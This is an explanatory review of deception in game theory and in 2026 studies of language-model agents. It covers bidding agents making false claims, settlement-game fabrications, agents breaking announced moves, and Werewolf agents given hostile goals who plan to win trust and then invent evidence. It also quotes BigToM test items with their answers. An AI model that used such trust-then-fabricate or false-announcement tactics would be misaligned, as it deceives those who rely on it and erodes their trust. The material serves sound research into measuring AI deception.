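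In a two-round example, a Servant has to answer a yes-or-no question each round. He has no idea of the right answer, but one other player knows it and advises him. A right answer wins the Servant 1 point in the first round and 3 in the second, and a wrong answer loses him the same number. The adviser is either an ally, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wins whatever the Servant loses and loses whatever he wins. The Servant starts out 60 percent sure that his adviser is an ally, and he finds out after each round whether the advice was good.

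An enemy who lies in the first round wins 1 point but reveals that he is an enemy. The Servant then ignores him in the second round and guesses, so both average zero points in that round. An enemy who tells the truth first loses 1 point, then lies and wins 3, for a total of 2. Every enemy therefore begins with the truth. This strategy earns the enemy more than lying first as long as the later stakes are more than twice the earlier ones.

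The Servant reasons correctly throughout. He learns nothing from good advice in the first round, since allies and enemies both give it, so he is still 60 percent sure that his adviser is an ally. His best choice is to follow the advice, which will be right 60 percent of the time. If the adviser is an enemy, however, the lie leads the Servant to assign the right answer a probability of 40 percent, when he would have assigned it 60 percent had he been told the truth. The lie is deceptive under both the intentional definition and Sobel's.

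In this version the enemy keeps trust he already had. Suppose instead that the Servant starts out only 40 percent sure that his adviser is an ally, which is too low for him to follow the second round's advice. In equilibrium, enemies tell the truth in the first round two times in three. Good advice raises the Servant's trust from 40 to 50 percent only because some enemies would already have lied. At 50 percent he is indifferent between following the adviser again and not, and he follows five times in six. That rate gives an enemy the same average total of 1 point whether he lies at once or waits.

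Evil players in Avalon can wait before sabotaging a quest, because they need only three failures in five quests. If Morgana supports an early quest, she gives the good side one success but may gain enough trust to join a later team. She may also be able to exploit that trust more than once, since a failed quest doesn't identify the saboteur. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a theory of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, concludes that their double game must eventually collapse, but Morgana has to keep hers going for five quests at most.

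### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Players can deceive each other even if nobody speaks or starts with a false belief. The mathematician Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* describes a small game that shows how. The deck has three cards, now usually called the Jack, Queen and King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can either match it or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

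Both players know the deck and the rules, and their interests are completely opposed. After a check, the second player's best strategy is to bet every King, check every Queen and bet a Jack one time in three. Betting the Jack is a bluff, because it can win only if the first player folds.

The rate of one in three comes from the position of a first player who has checked with a Queen and now faces a bet. Let x be the probability that the second player bets a Jack. The opponent was equally likely to have a Jack or a King, but bets every King and only a fraction x of Jacks, so the chance that this bet is a bluff is x/(1 + x). Folding loses 1 chip. Matching the bet wins 2 chips against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. These options are equally good on average when

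(2x − 2)/(1 + x) = −1,

which gives x = 1/3. If the second player bluffed less often, the Queen would always fold and the King would never win an extra chip. If the second player bluffed more often, the Queen would always match the bet. The first player's best response is to match just often enough that a Jack does no better by bluffing than by checking. The benefit of bluffing comes from the Kings, which win more when opponents have to worry about Jacks.

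A bluff can deceive even an opponent who knows how often to expect it. Eilat and Neeman argue that one can judge deception only against what the listener expects in equilibrium, since a speaker cannot deceive someone who doesn't believe him. But a first player with a Queen has good reason to partly believe a bet, because three in four of the bets she faces come from a King. When the second player bets with a Jack, the probability that the first player gives to the Jack falls from 50 to 25 percent. A check would have raised it to 100 percent, because the second player never checks a King. The bluff is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense. Knowing how often the second player bluffs keeps the first player's beliefs accurate on average, but it doesn't reveal which bets are bluffs.

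The answer is the same under the intentional definition if assigning a 75 percent probability to the bluffer having a King counts as believing it. If belief requires near certainty, the bluffer has tried to deceive but has only created doubt. The same bet doesn't deceive a first player who has checked with a King, because that player knows that the opponent has a Jack or a Queen and would have checked with a Queen.

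Kuhn poker shows that imperfect information and conflicting interests can produce deception even when no player starts with a false belief. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) similarly lists private information, actions that rivals observe imperfectly, and some competition as the essential parts of a model of deception over time.

Secret cards and opposed interests do not always lead to bluffing, however. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet, and when it is twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. The first player checks every card, so a second player with the Jack is equally likely to face the Queen or the King. Compared with checking, betting the Jack gains 2 chips if an opponent with the Queen folds, but loses 2 more if an opponent with the King calls. The larger bet has raised the loss from a failed bluff until it equals the gain from a successful one, so bluffing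 has no advantage.

### Merlin and his mixed audience

Merlin and the Servants want the same outcome, and he would name the evil players to a Servant if he could do so privately. But the Assassin hears whatever he says at the table, so he has a reason to hide what he knows even from his allies.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a speaker who knows which of two possible states is true and two listeners who each act on what they hear. The speaker's total payoff is the sum of his payoffs from the two listeners. Suppose that, in either state, he gains 3 if an ally learns the truth and loses 5 if an enemy does. He will be honest with the ally in private. In public, honesty would leave him with a net loss of 2, so neither listener can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, meaning that the presence of one listener ruins honest communication with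 the other. If he lost only 2 when the enemy learned the truth, he would still be honest in public, and even the enemy could rely on what he said.

Addressing two audiences together can also make a speaker honest when it would mislead either one alone. A firm would like to exaggerate its profits to the agency that rates its bonds and understate them to its union. Neither can trust what the firm tells it in private, but a public statement may be credible because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other.

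Avalon doesn't fit the model exactly. In the model, both listeners learn the same fact, but in Avalon the Assassin already knows who is evil and learns from Merlin's accusations only which player is Merlin. Merlin is hiding both what he knows and the fact that he knows it. Bils and colleagues study a similar case, in which a spy holds back secret information to seem ignorant, so that the target will act more openly.

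Whether Merlin should hint depends on how much each hint reveals about his identity. Suppose that without hints the good side completes its three quests half the time and the Assassin guesses at random among four players. Good then wins 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent of games. If hints raise the chance of completing the quests to 80 percent but also raise the Assassin's chance of finding Merlin to 60 percent, good wins 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. At that 80 percent completion rate, Merlin should hint only if the Assassin's chance of finding him stays below about 53 percent.

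Merlin may have to do more than withhold what he knows. To look like an ordinary Servant, he might approve a team that he knows includes Morgana, or voice doubts about a player he knows is good. He wants the Servants to believe that he knows no more than they do, because a Servant who realized the truth might start deferring to him and give him away. He is then intentionally deceiving people who share his interests. His vote may also lead the Servants to trust Morgana, a result he doesn't want but accepts to protect his cover.

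Without the Assassin, Merlin would have no reason to mislead anyone on his own side. A conflict of interest still causes the deception, but the conflict is with the Assassin, not with the teammates he misleads. Wang and colleagues call conflicting interests the "primary driver" of deception, which is true of Merlin only if the conflict can be with anyone who is listening.

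## What language models do when interests are aligned or opposed

If conflicting interests are the main cause of deception, language-model agents should mislead one another more when their goals clash than when they share a goal. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured deception among agents bidding for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder's prompt described its real skills, costs and limits, while the client saw only the bids. The researchers tested six models with one bid per session, and a separate model, GPT-4o, compared the bids with the private descriptions. When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception, 84 to 94 percent of sessions contained at least one falsehood. Because every bidder wanted the contract, these rates can't show whether the models made more false claims than they would have with nothing to win.

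Other experiments vary the agents' goals or payoffs, and at first sight their results contradict one another.

### A small bias and a false number

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the receiver tries to match a number between 0 and 1 and the sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher than the number by a fixed bias. The prompt gave the model the number, the bias and both players' payoffs, and asked for one short message. The study used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 numbers for each. It had three main prompts: one was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. The study collected 39,569 messages, including those from some follow-up tests.

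Every model reported the number exactly when it had no bias. When the models had a bias, they added it to the number, so a model that saw 0.45 and had a bias of 0.12 would typically write 0.57. At the smallest bias, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of the number plus the bias. The messages revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoffs.

The messages were inflated but very informative. The researchers scored informativeness from 0, if the messages revealed nothing about the number, to 1, if they always revealed which of 20 equal bands it was in.

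| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models therefore revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the theory predicts for players with a known conflict. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its replies.)

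It is hard to say whether these messages were deceptive. Most were bare numbers, so "0.57" could mean "the number is 0.57", which would be a lie, or "choose 0.57", which would openly state what the sender wants. A receiver who took 0.57 at face value would choose what the sender hoped for, but one who knew the pattern would subtract 0.12 and recover the true number. The experiment had no live receiver. Instead, a program learned from the logged messages which reports went with which numbers, so it could correct for the exaggeration and was not deceived in Sobel's sense.

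Against such a receiver, the vague messages of the equilibrium would only have increased the sender's average loss. The models' openness is therefore weak evidence that they would stay open when vagueness would benefit them.

Some of the models could produce the vague strategy when given a hint, but none of the eight adopted it without one. In a follow-up test, the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named one of the correct intervals in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

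A model might pass this test by recalling a textbook formula or fitting a pattern to the number of intervals it is given, so the researchers also tried an interval count for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 percent of messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 percent. The researchers took these counts directly from the text because their original analysis program had misread "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 look far less informative than it was.

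The effect of conflicting interests is clearest when the bias changes from 0 to 0.01. This tiny difference moved almost every report away from the truth and toward the sender's preferred result. Since the models shifted their reports by the exact bias and did not try to hide the pattern, they may have been naming the result they wanted without planning to mislead.

### Four agents with one goal

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a 2026 conference paper, Shi, Zhang and colleagues report that agents that shared a cooperative goal sent deceptive messages at a higher rate than competing agents. This result seems to count against the conflict theory. Shi's thesis describes the experiment in full.

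Four GPT-5.4 agents gather supplies for a shared settlement. They move among four regions (Forest, River, Mines and Plains), and each sees only the region it is in. The settlement starts with ten units of food and eight of water and uses one of each per round. If either runs out, everyone loses. A game lasts ten rounds. In each round, an agent writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers something, deposits supplies or stays put.

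The experimenters changed one sentence in the prompt, which gave the agent's personal goal. In the aligned groups, all four agents had to keep the settlement alive. In the competitive groups, each agent had to finish with more resources than anyone else. The mixed groups had two agents with the survival goal, one competitor, and one that only had to visit every region. Each type of group played 50 games, which gives 2,000 agent-rounds (one agent in one round) per type.

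| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a deceptive label | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Messages of any kind per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Settlements that survived | 100% | 100% | 94% |

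The competitive agents sent half as many messages as the aligned agents, spent more of their turns gathering, and deposited supplies about half as often. They often planned privately to withhold information, which accounts for their high rate of planned deception. In 92.9 percent of the rounds in which a competitive agent planned to deceive, it sent no deceptive message.

Made-up claims also became more common as the games went on. Between the first and last rounds, their share of messages rose from 15.3 to 31.8 percent in the aligned groups, from 5.0 to 35.7 percent in the mixed groups, and from 8.3 to 41.3 percent in the competitive groups. Shi links this rise to scarcity, because the settlement's supplies were running down, but notes that threats also became more frequent and the end of the game was approaching. The aligned groups were not under great pressure, however, since all their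 settlements survived, with an average of about five units of food and four of water to spare.

Shi concludes from these results that deception among language-model agents doesn't require a conflict of interest. Whether that follows depends on the criteria for labeling a message deceptive.

### True reports and honest mistakes

The experimenters' program compared each report with a log of what its sender had personally seen. It labeled a report a fabrication if the report described a region the sender had never visited or mentioned something the sender had not seen there. Suppose one agent finds five units of gold in the Mines and tells a second agent, who has never been there. If the second agent passes on the news, the program labels that report a fabrication even though it is true.

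Shi chose this rule because the second agent presents hearsay as its own observation. But the agents could send only two kinds of message, a promise or a report of "what you observed", so they had no recognized way to mark information as secondhand. The rule is also likely to affect aligned agents more than competitive ones. Agents trying to help one another have more reason to pass on news, and they receive more of it because their partners talk more.

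The program could also label a mistake as a fabrication. An agent's prompt included a summary of only the last two rounds, so an agent that had seen the River early in the game might later confuse it with somewhere else. In the first round of one game, an agent running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini stood in the Forest, saw one unit of food and no water, and announced that it had found three units of water. This looks like an error, because the agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive and it had nothing to gain by sending its partners to look for water that wasn't there.

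Word choice could also affect how the program labeled a statement. The program treated "found" and "discovered" as claims about a discovery event, which the game generated separately from the starting supplies. Applied literally, this rule would label "I found one food here" a fabrication whenever the food had been there from the start.

These possibilities may explain why the labels were spread very unevenly across the aligned agents' four starting positions, even though these agents all ran on the same model and had the same goal.

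| Starting region | What it held at the start | Deceptive messages, aligned groups | Deceptive messages, competitive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1 food | 18.40% | 19.60% |
| River | 1 food, 4 water | 23.17% | 15.62% |
| Plains | Nothing | 38.07% | 25.41% |
| Mines | 3 gold | 38.70% | 27.74% |

Starting position made a bigger difference among aligned agents than switching from a shared goal to a competitive one made overall. In the Forest seat, the aligned agents even had a slightly lower rate than the competitive ones. Perhaps agents that began with no food or water nearby had less to report firsthand. Shi suggests that the order of the agents may have played a part, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of starting position.

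The exact rates are also uncertain. For the same model and types of group, an appendix table gives deception rates of 32.44 percent for aligned agents, 22.37 percent for mixed groups and 17.51 percent for competitive ones. It also gives the rate of planned deception among competitive agents as 42.35 percent of agent-rounds instead of 24.65 percent. Aligned agents still have the highest deception rate, but mixed groups now rank second and competitive ones third, the reverse of their earlier order.

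Most of the aligned agents' deceptive messages do not seem to meet the intentional definition of deception, because the agents' plans usually contained no matching intention. Shi explains that the model tends to produce plausible claims when it lacks direct observations. The resulting misinformation could still do as much damage as lies, but it is not evidence that aligned agents wanted to mislead their partners.

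A plan is imperfect evidence of an agent's intentions, since the agent may leave out its real reasons. The aligned agents were also partly rivals, because all the agents were told that, if the settlement survived, the game would rank them by how much gold they held.

The planned deception of the competitive agents raises the opposite problem. Each agent had to think about "what's in your interest to share or keep private" before writing a strategy that included what it would and wouldn't share. If the agent wrote that it would keep its supplies secret and then sent nothing, a second model acting as judge could count this as premeditated deception. In most such cases the agent was only withholding information, and a plan to keep its inventory private doesn't show that it wanted anyone to keep believing something false.

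By Shi's figures, agents planned to deceive and then sent a deceptive message in about 1.8 percent of agent-rounds in the aligned groups, 1.5 percent in the mixed groups and 1.8 percent in the competitive groups. The competitive agents sent half as many messages, so planned deception was about twice as common per message. The conflict theory predicts this, but each percentage is based on only 30 to 37 such rounds. The finding that competition made the agents secretive is more reliable.

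### When agents must announce something

*When Agents Lie*, another 2026 conference paper, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tested agents that could not stay silent. Groups of five agents wrote private plans, announced their moves in games such as the Diner's Dilemma, and then chose what to do. The researchers tested three models in six games, with 20 runs of ten rounds for each combination. Including some groups that mixed the models, the study covered about 126,000 agent-rounds.

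Each plan stated the move the agent intended to make and the move it would announce. If the agent's actual move differed from its announcement, the experimenters could check whether it had planned the difference. The table shows how often agents did not make the move they announced when all five ran on the same model, with the share of those cases that were planned in parentheses.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
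|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% | 25.0% (75.2%) |

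Of these games, Weakest Link comes closest to a shared interest. The lowest contribution limits everyone's payoff, so players do best if they coordinate. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke fewer announcements in this game than in any other, and Claude broke none in 1,000 agent-rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, where the selfish order is always better for the individual player, GPT-5.2 and Llama almost always broke their announcements, and had nearly always planned to.

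Conflicting interests can't explain every result in the table, though. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke its word about a quarter as often as the other two models, even though all three faced the same payoffs. Llama was more reliable in the Tragedy of the Commons, where players are tempted to overfish a shared lake, than in Weakest Link.

Some broken announcements seem to have been sincere when they were made. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if someone makes a sacrifice, but each player would rather it were somebody else. GPT-5.2 often announced that it would volunteer, heard others say the same, and then dropped out. When it broke its word in this game, its announcement had matched its private plan more than 95 percent of the time. The conflict of interest gave it a reason to change its mind.

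Agents can stop lying while their interests still conflict, as Claude and GPT-5.2 did when they played the Diner's Dilemma in mixed groups. In the first round, both models announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, which they had ordered throughout. Their false announcements had gained them nothing, since neither model was ordering the cheap meal in response. This fits the theory of cheap talk between players with a known conflict.

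The experiment's format encouraged planned deception in two ways. Agents had to announce something, so a competitive agent could hide its intentions only with a false or misleading announcement, whereas an agent in the settlement game could hide what it knew by saying nothing. The planning form also had separate entries for the intended and announced moves, which suggested to agents that the two might differ. Shi also points out that the settlement agents had no payoff table showing when breaking a promise would benefit them, and that the experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most.

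An earlier experiment in the thesis used the same six games for a single round but assigned the agents' announcements. The prompt gave each of nine models its own announcement and those of the other players, and the model then chose its move. The models departed from their assigned announcements 56.6 percent of the time, and most often their reasoning either ignored the announcement or did not acknowledge that they were breaking it.

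The models were also less likely to break an announcement when doing so would hurt other players. On average, they took the chance to gain 72.9 percent of the time when it wouldn't hurt the group, but only 38.4 percent of the time when it would. If conflict were the main reason for broken promises, we would expect the second figure to be higher. But a model that didn't choose its announcement had little reason to treat it as a promise, so these rates are better evidence about how models respond to payoffs than about lying.

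### One Werewolf player with a different goal

A cleaner test of the effect of conflict is to change what one player wants while leaving everyone's information and powers the same. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) did this with Werewolf, a hidden-role game similar to Avalon. Two werewolves hide among six villagers and kill someone each night. Each day, the players debate and may vote someone out. The village wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they match the remaining villagers in number. One villager, the Seer, secretly learns a player's role each night. Another, the Doctor, protects one player from attack.

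In the altered games, one player received a new goal, either to survive regardless of which team won or to make their own team lose. The experimenters tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

When everyone had the usual goals, the village won an average of 70.75 percent of games. A villager who wanted the village to lose significantly reduced its chances of winning in all four models, whatever the villager's role. In the Qwen games, for example, making an ordinary villager hostile cut the village's win rate from 70 to 33 percent. A hostile Seer could do the most harm, lowering the win rate by as much as 57 percentage points.

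Selfishness had a smaller effect on average. A villager who cared only about surviving reduced the village's win rate by 13.75 points, and most individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The drop was largest when the Doctor was selfish. With Llama, the village won 67 percent of games with a normal Doctor, 40 percent with a selfish one and 30 percent with a hostile one. Selfish Doctors protected themselves far more often than normal ones. In the Qwen games, they did so on 38 percent of nights, up from 5.7 percent.

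These win rates measure harm, which a player can do without deceiving anyone. For example, a hostile Doctor can leave the Seer unprotected, and a hostile villager can vote against an ally. The agents' private reasoning gives better evidence of deception. Fauchard and colleagues read the passages most typical of each goal and found that hostile Seers planned to win trust with genuine results and then invent evidence against innocent players, while Seers with the usual goal planned to share what they had learned. Both had the same role and power to investigate, so the difference in goals probably explains their different plans.

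The researchers used a program to represent each passage of text as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. By this measure, the players' private reasoning differed clearly by goal, apart from some overlap between normal and selfish werewolves, but their public statements overlapped heavily. An observer who saw only the conversation would have had trouble telling a loyal player from a hostile one. The hostile players voted differently from loyal ones, but the votes were secret, and the other players' votes against them hardly changed.

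The researchers also asked the unaltered players, twice a day, whether anyone was pursuing a goal that didn't fit their role. In more than 90 percent of their answers, the players said nobody was. The question excluded werewolves who were playing normally, so the players had to distinguish a disloyal villager from an ordinary enemy, which is harder than finding a werewolf.

Public speech did differ in how often Seers revealed their role. Seers with the usual goal did so in 36 percent of their statements, compared with 20 percent for selfish Seers and 22 percent for hostile ones. Like the competitive agents in the settlement game, Seers shared less information when their interests diverged from the group's.

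### Choosing to become the enemy

In all of these experiments, the prompt or the rules of the game determined the agents' interests. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) let the agents choose. Five players go on three missions together, and each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector before every mission. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors. Defectors earn points by sabotaging it, with a large bonus if the cooperators don't catch them. The researchers set the rewards so that both roles were worth considering, and ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models.

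The twelve models' cooperation rates ranged from 20 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 95 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates also varied with the story around the game. The researchers used ten themes, including insurance, policing and a fantasy quest, but kept the rules the same. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated when the game was about insurance claims, but only 12 percent of the time when it was about policing.

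When Olson and colleagues multiplied every reward by ten, most of the eight open models they tested changed their choices only slightly. Some responded more when the researchers raised only the points at stake in accusing a defector. How readily a model takes a deceptive role therefore depends on its training and the story as well as the rewards.

To do well, a defector needs to conceal the decision to defect, though the decision is not itself a lie. Most of the defectors' successful deceptive statements steered the discussion or, after an accusation, blamed somebody else, and few were outright falsehoods. Claude divided its deceptive statements almost evenly between steering and blaming. A test that looks only for false statements would miss most of this deception.

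### How much conflict explains

Wang and colleagues' description of conflict as the "primary driver" of deception is fair for Avalon, where the rules create two hostile teams and the prompts tell the evil players to mislead the good ones, but it is too broad for language-model agents in general. In Werewolf, players with a hostile goal planned deceit, while loyal players in the same role did not, which is good evidence that conflict can motivate deliberate deception. Whether an agent then lies depends on the model, on whether anyone is likely to believe the lie, and on whether the agent could get the same benefit by staying quiet.

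Conflicting interests explain much less of the false information that agents give their own teammates. An agent can misremember a region or invent a supply of water without intending to mislead anyone. To find out how often aligned agents deceive rather than make mistakes, experimenters would need to record both what each agent had seen and what it had heard from others. They would also need to vary the agents' goals separately from whether the agents can stay silent.

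## False initial beliefs: the BigToM test

A player can hold a false belief about a game before anyone tries to mislead them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the BigToM story of Noor and the milk, a variation on an experiment that psychologists have used since the 1980s.

In the false-belief task, a person follows a short story and predicts what a mistaken character will do. In the best-known version, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The correct prediction is that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back, because she still believes the ball is there. The task works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the ball alone, a test-taker could give the right answer by thinking only about where the ball is, without considering what Sally believes.

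Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in a 1983 paper on young children's understanding of deception. To deceive someone on purpose or recognize a deceiver, a person has to understand that others can hold false beliefs and will act on them. Psychologists call the general ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". Children begin to judge other people's beliefs accurately at about age four, according to research quoted in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026).

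Early tests of language models borrowed these stories or imitated them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two with conflicting results. Michal Kosinski used forty newly written false-belief tasks and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks and found that GPT-3.5 often failed. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model didn't take into account that the character could now see the popcorn.

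### How BigToM builds its stories

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, wanted a larger test with better controls, made of stories that models could not have seen in training. They wrote a template in which each part of the story causes the next:

1. A character wants something.
2. The character sees or does something, and forms a belief as a result.
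3. An event changes the world, so the belief is no longer true.
4. The character either notices the event or doesn't.
5. The character acts.

Noor is a barista making a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, with one sentence for each part. The researchers then combined the sentences of each story in 25 ways to make the 5,000 items, so the test has the variety of 200 stories rather than 5,000. They concentrated on six combinations. With plausible actions filled in, Noor's six versions look like this:

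| Version | How the story ends | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, true | Noor sees the swap | What does she believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk |
| Forward belief, false | Noor doesn't see the swap | What does she believe is in the pitcher? | Oat milk |
| Forward action, true | Noor sees the swap | What will she do? | Get more oat milk |
| Forward action, false | Noor doesn't see the swap | What will she do? | Use the milk in the pitcher |
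| Backward belief, true | Noor gets more oat milk | What does she believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk |
| Backward belief, false | Noor uses the milk in the pitcher | What does she believe is in the pitcher? | Oat milk |

Forward belief takes one step, from what Noor saw to what she believes. Forward action takes two, because the model has to work out her belief and then combine it with her wish to serve oat milk. In the backward versions, the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap, and the model has to infer this from what she does next.

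Each version also comes in two forms. One states, before the swap, that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. The other leaves the reader to infer this from the fact that she filled it. Stating the belief should make the problem easier, since it removes a step. But a careless reader could copy the stated belief as the answer, which is right if Noor misses the swap and wrong if she sees it.

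### Why the answers count in pairs

A model could get every false-belief item right without understanding anything about Noor, by ignoring the swap and always answering "oat milk". To rule this out, Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also got the matching true-belief item right. A model that always answers "oat milk" fails every true-belief item, so its joint score is zero. A model that always answers "almond milk" also scores zero, because it reports what is in the pitcher regardless of what Noor knows. Random guessing would get half the items of each type right, but only a quarter of the pairs.

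The joint score therefore measures whether a model changes its answer when Noor's knowledge changes. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) scores BigToM by a similar rule.

### What the models of 2023 could do

The table gives joint scores for six models tested zero-shot, with no worked example in the prompt. The first score in each cell is for stories that don't state the initial belief, and the second is for stories that do.

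| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .97 / .90 | .79 / .90 | .40 / .40 |
| Claude 2 | .68 / .52 | .34 / .47 | .39 / .24 |
| Claude 1.3 | .81 / .59 | .27 / .42 | .33 / .15 |
| GPT-3.5 | .53 / .31 | .17 / .20 | .18 / .07 |
| text-davinci-003 | .65 / .25 | .25 / .29 | .24 / .09 |
| LLaMA 65B | .51 / .41 | .45 / .46 | .40 / .34 |

Only GPT-4 did well on both forward tasks. The others often repeated the stated belief even after the character had seen the world change. The clearest case is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Adding a sentence that stated the initial belief raised its accuracy on false forward beliefs from 82 to 98 percent but cut its accuracy on true ones from 82 to 27 percent, so the false-belief scores alone would be misleading.

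GPT-4's joint score on backward belief was .40 whether or not the story stated the initial belief, but it made different mistakes. We can use the joint score and its separate scores for true and false beliefs to work out how often it got one, both or neither version of a story right.

| GPT-4 on backward belief | Belief not stated | Belief stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the true-belief version | 86% | 62% |
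| Right on the false-belief version | 53% | 77% |
| Right on both | 40% | 40% |
| Right on the true-belief version only | 46% | 22% |
| Right on the false-belief version only | 13% | 37% |
| Wrong on both | 1% | 1% |

Each question has two possible answers, and the right one differs between the versions, so a model that gets only one version right must have given the same answer to both. GPT-4 did this for about 59 percent of stories in each column, as if the character's action made no difference. The answer it repeated was usually the real state of the world when the story didn't state the initial belief, and the stated belief when it did.

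People also found these questions hard. Twenty people answered the items that stated the initial belief, and on backward belief they were right 82 percent of the time when the belief was true and 72 percent when it was false. GPT-4 scored 62 and 77 percent, well behind people on true beliefs and slightly ahead on false ones. Gandhi and colleagues don't report a joint score for people, but if the same people had answered both versions of every story, they would have got at least 54 percent of pairs right, compared with GPT-4's 40 percent. However, the people had seen an example first, and GPT-4's joint score on the same items rose to 49 percent when its prompt included one.

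Gandhi and colleagues think people struggled because a character's action doesn't prove what the character knew. The wording of some stories may also have confused them. In one, Azola believes that a package on her doorstep contains a book. The wind blows the package away, and a neighbor replaces it with one containing a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original package. The official answer is that she believes "the package" contains a scarf, because her action suggests that she knows about the switch. But a reader could easily take "the package" to mean the one she just retrieved, which contains the book.

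GPT-4 wrote the test and also scored highest on it, so the researchers had Claude 2 write 30 more stories to check whether this gave GPT-4 an advantage. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on both sets, while Claude 2 scored 68 percent on its own stories and 71 percent on GPT-4's. Neither model therefore had an obvious advantage on the stories it wrote. GPT-4 also had no trouble following the stories. When a harmless event, such as a musician starting to play nearby, replaced the important one, its joint scores were all at least .94.

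### Near-perfect averages and what they leave out

By 2025, most leading models scored close to 100 percent on BigToM. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reported scores from 93.6 percent for QwQ 32B to 99.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, without special prompting. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's .40 and do not show that models had mastered backward belief, because they are averages over single questions rather than joint scores, and they come from a filtered set of items. The researchers had found errors in BigToM, so they asked 510 people to answer 600 items and kept only the 249 on which more than 90 percent agreed. This was a sensible way to remove faulty items, but it probably also removed many of the backward-belief questions that people find difficult.

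Backward belief improved more slowly where researchers tested it separately. Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, asked a later version of GPT-4 to reason step by step, and it got 41 percent of backward pairs right. A prompt that led it through the character's desire and action before asking about the belief raised this to 51 percent. The same prompt took GPT-3.5, a weaker model, from 47.5 to 70 percent. (Wang and colleagues also used BigToM to test their own prompting method, ReCon.)

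In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, Hu and Zhu (2026) tested three small models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters. All three scored close to the maximum on the forward tasks, which much larger models had failed in 2023. On the backward-belief tasks, they got 57.5 to 86 percent of true-belief items right but only 40 to 46.5 percent of false-belief items, which is worse than guessing.

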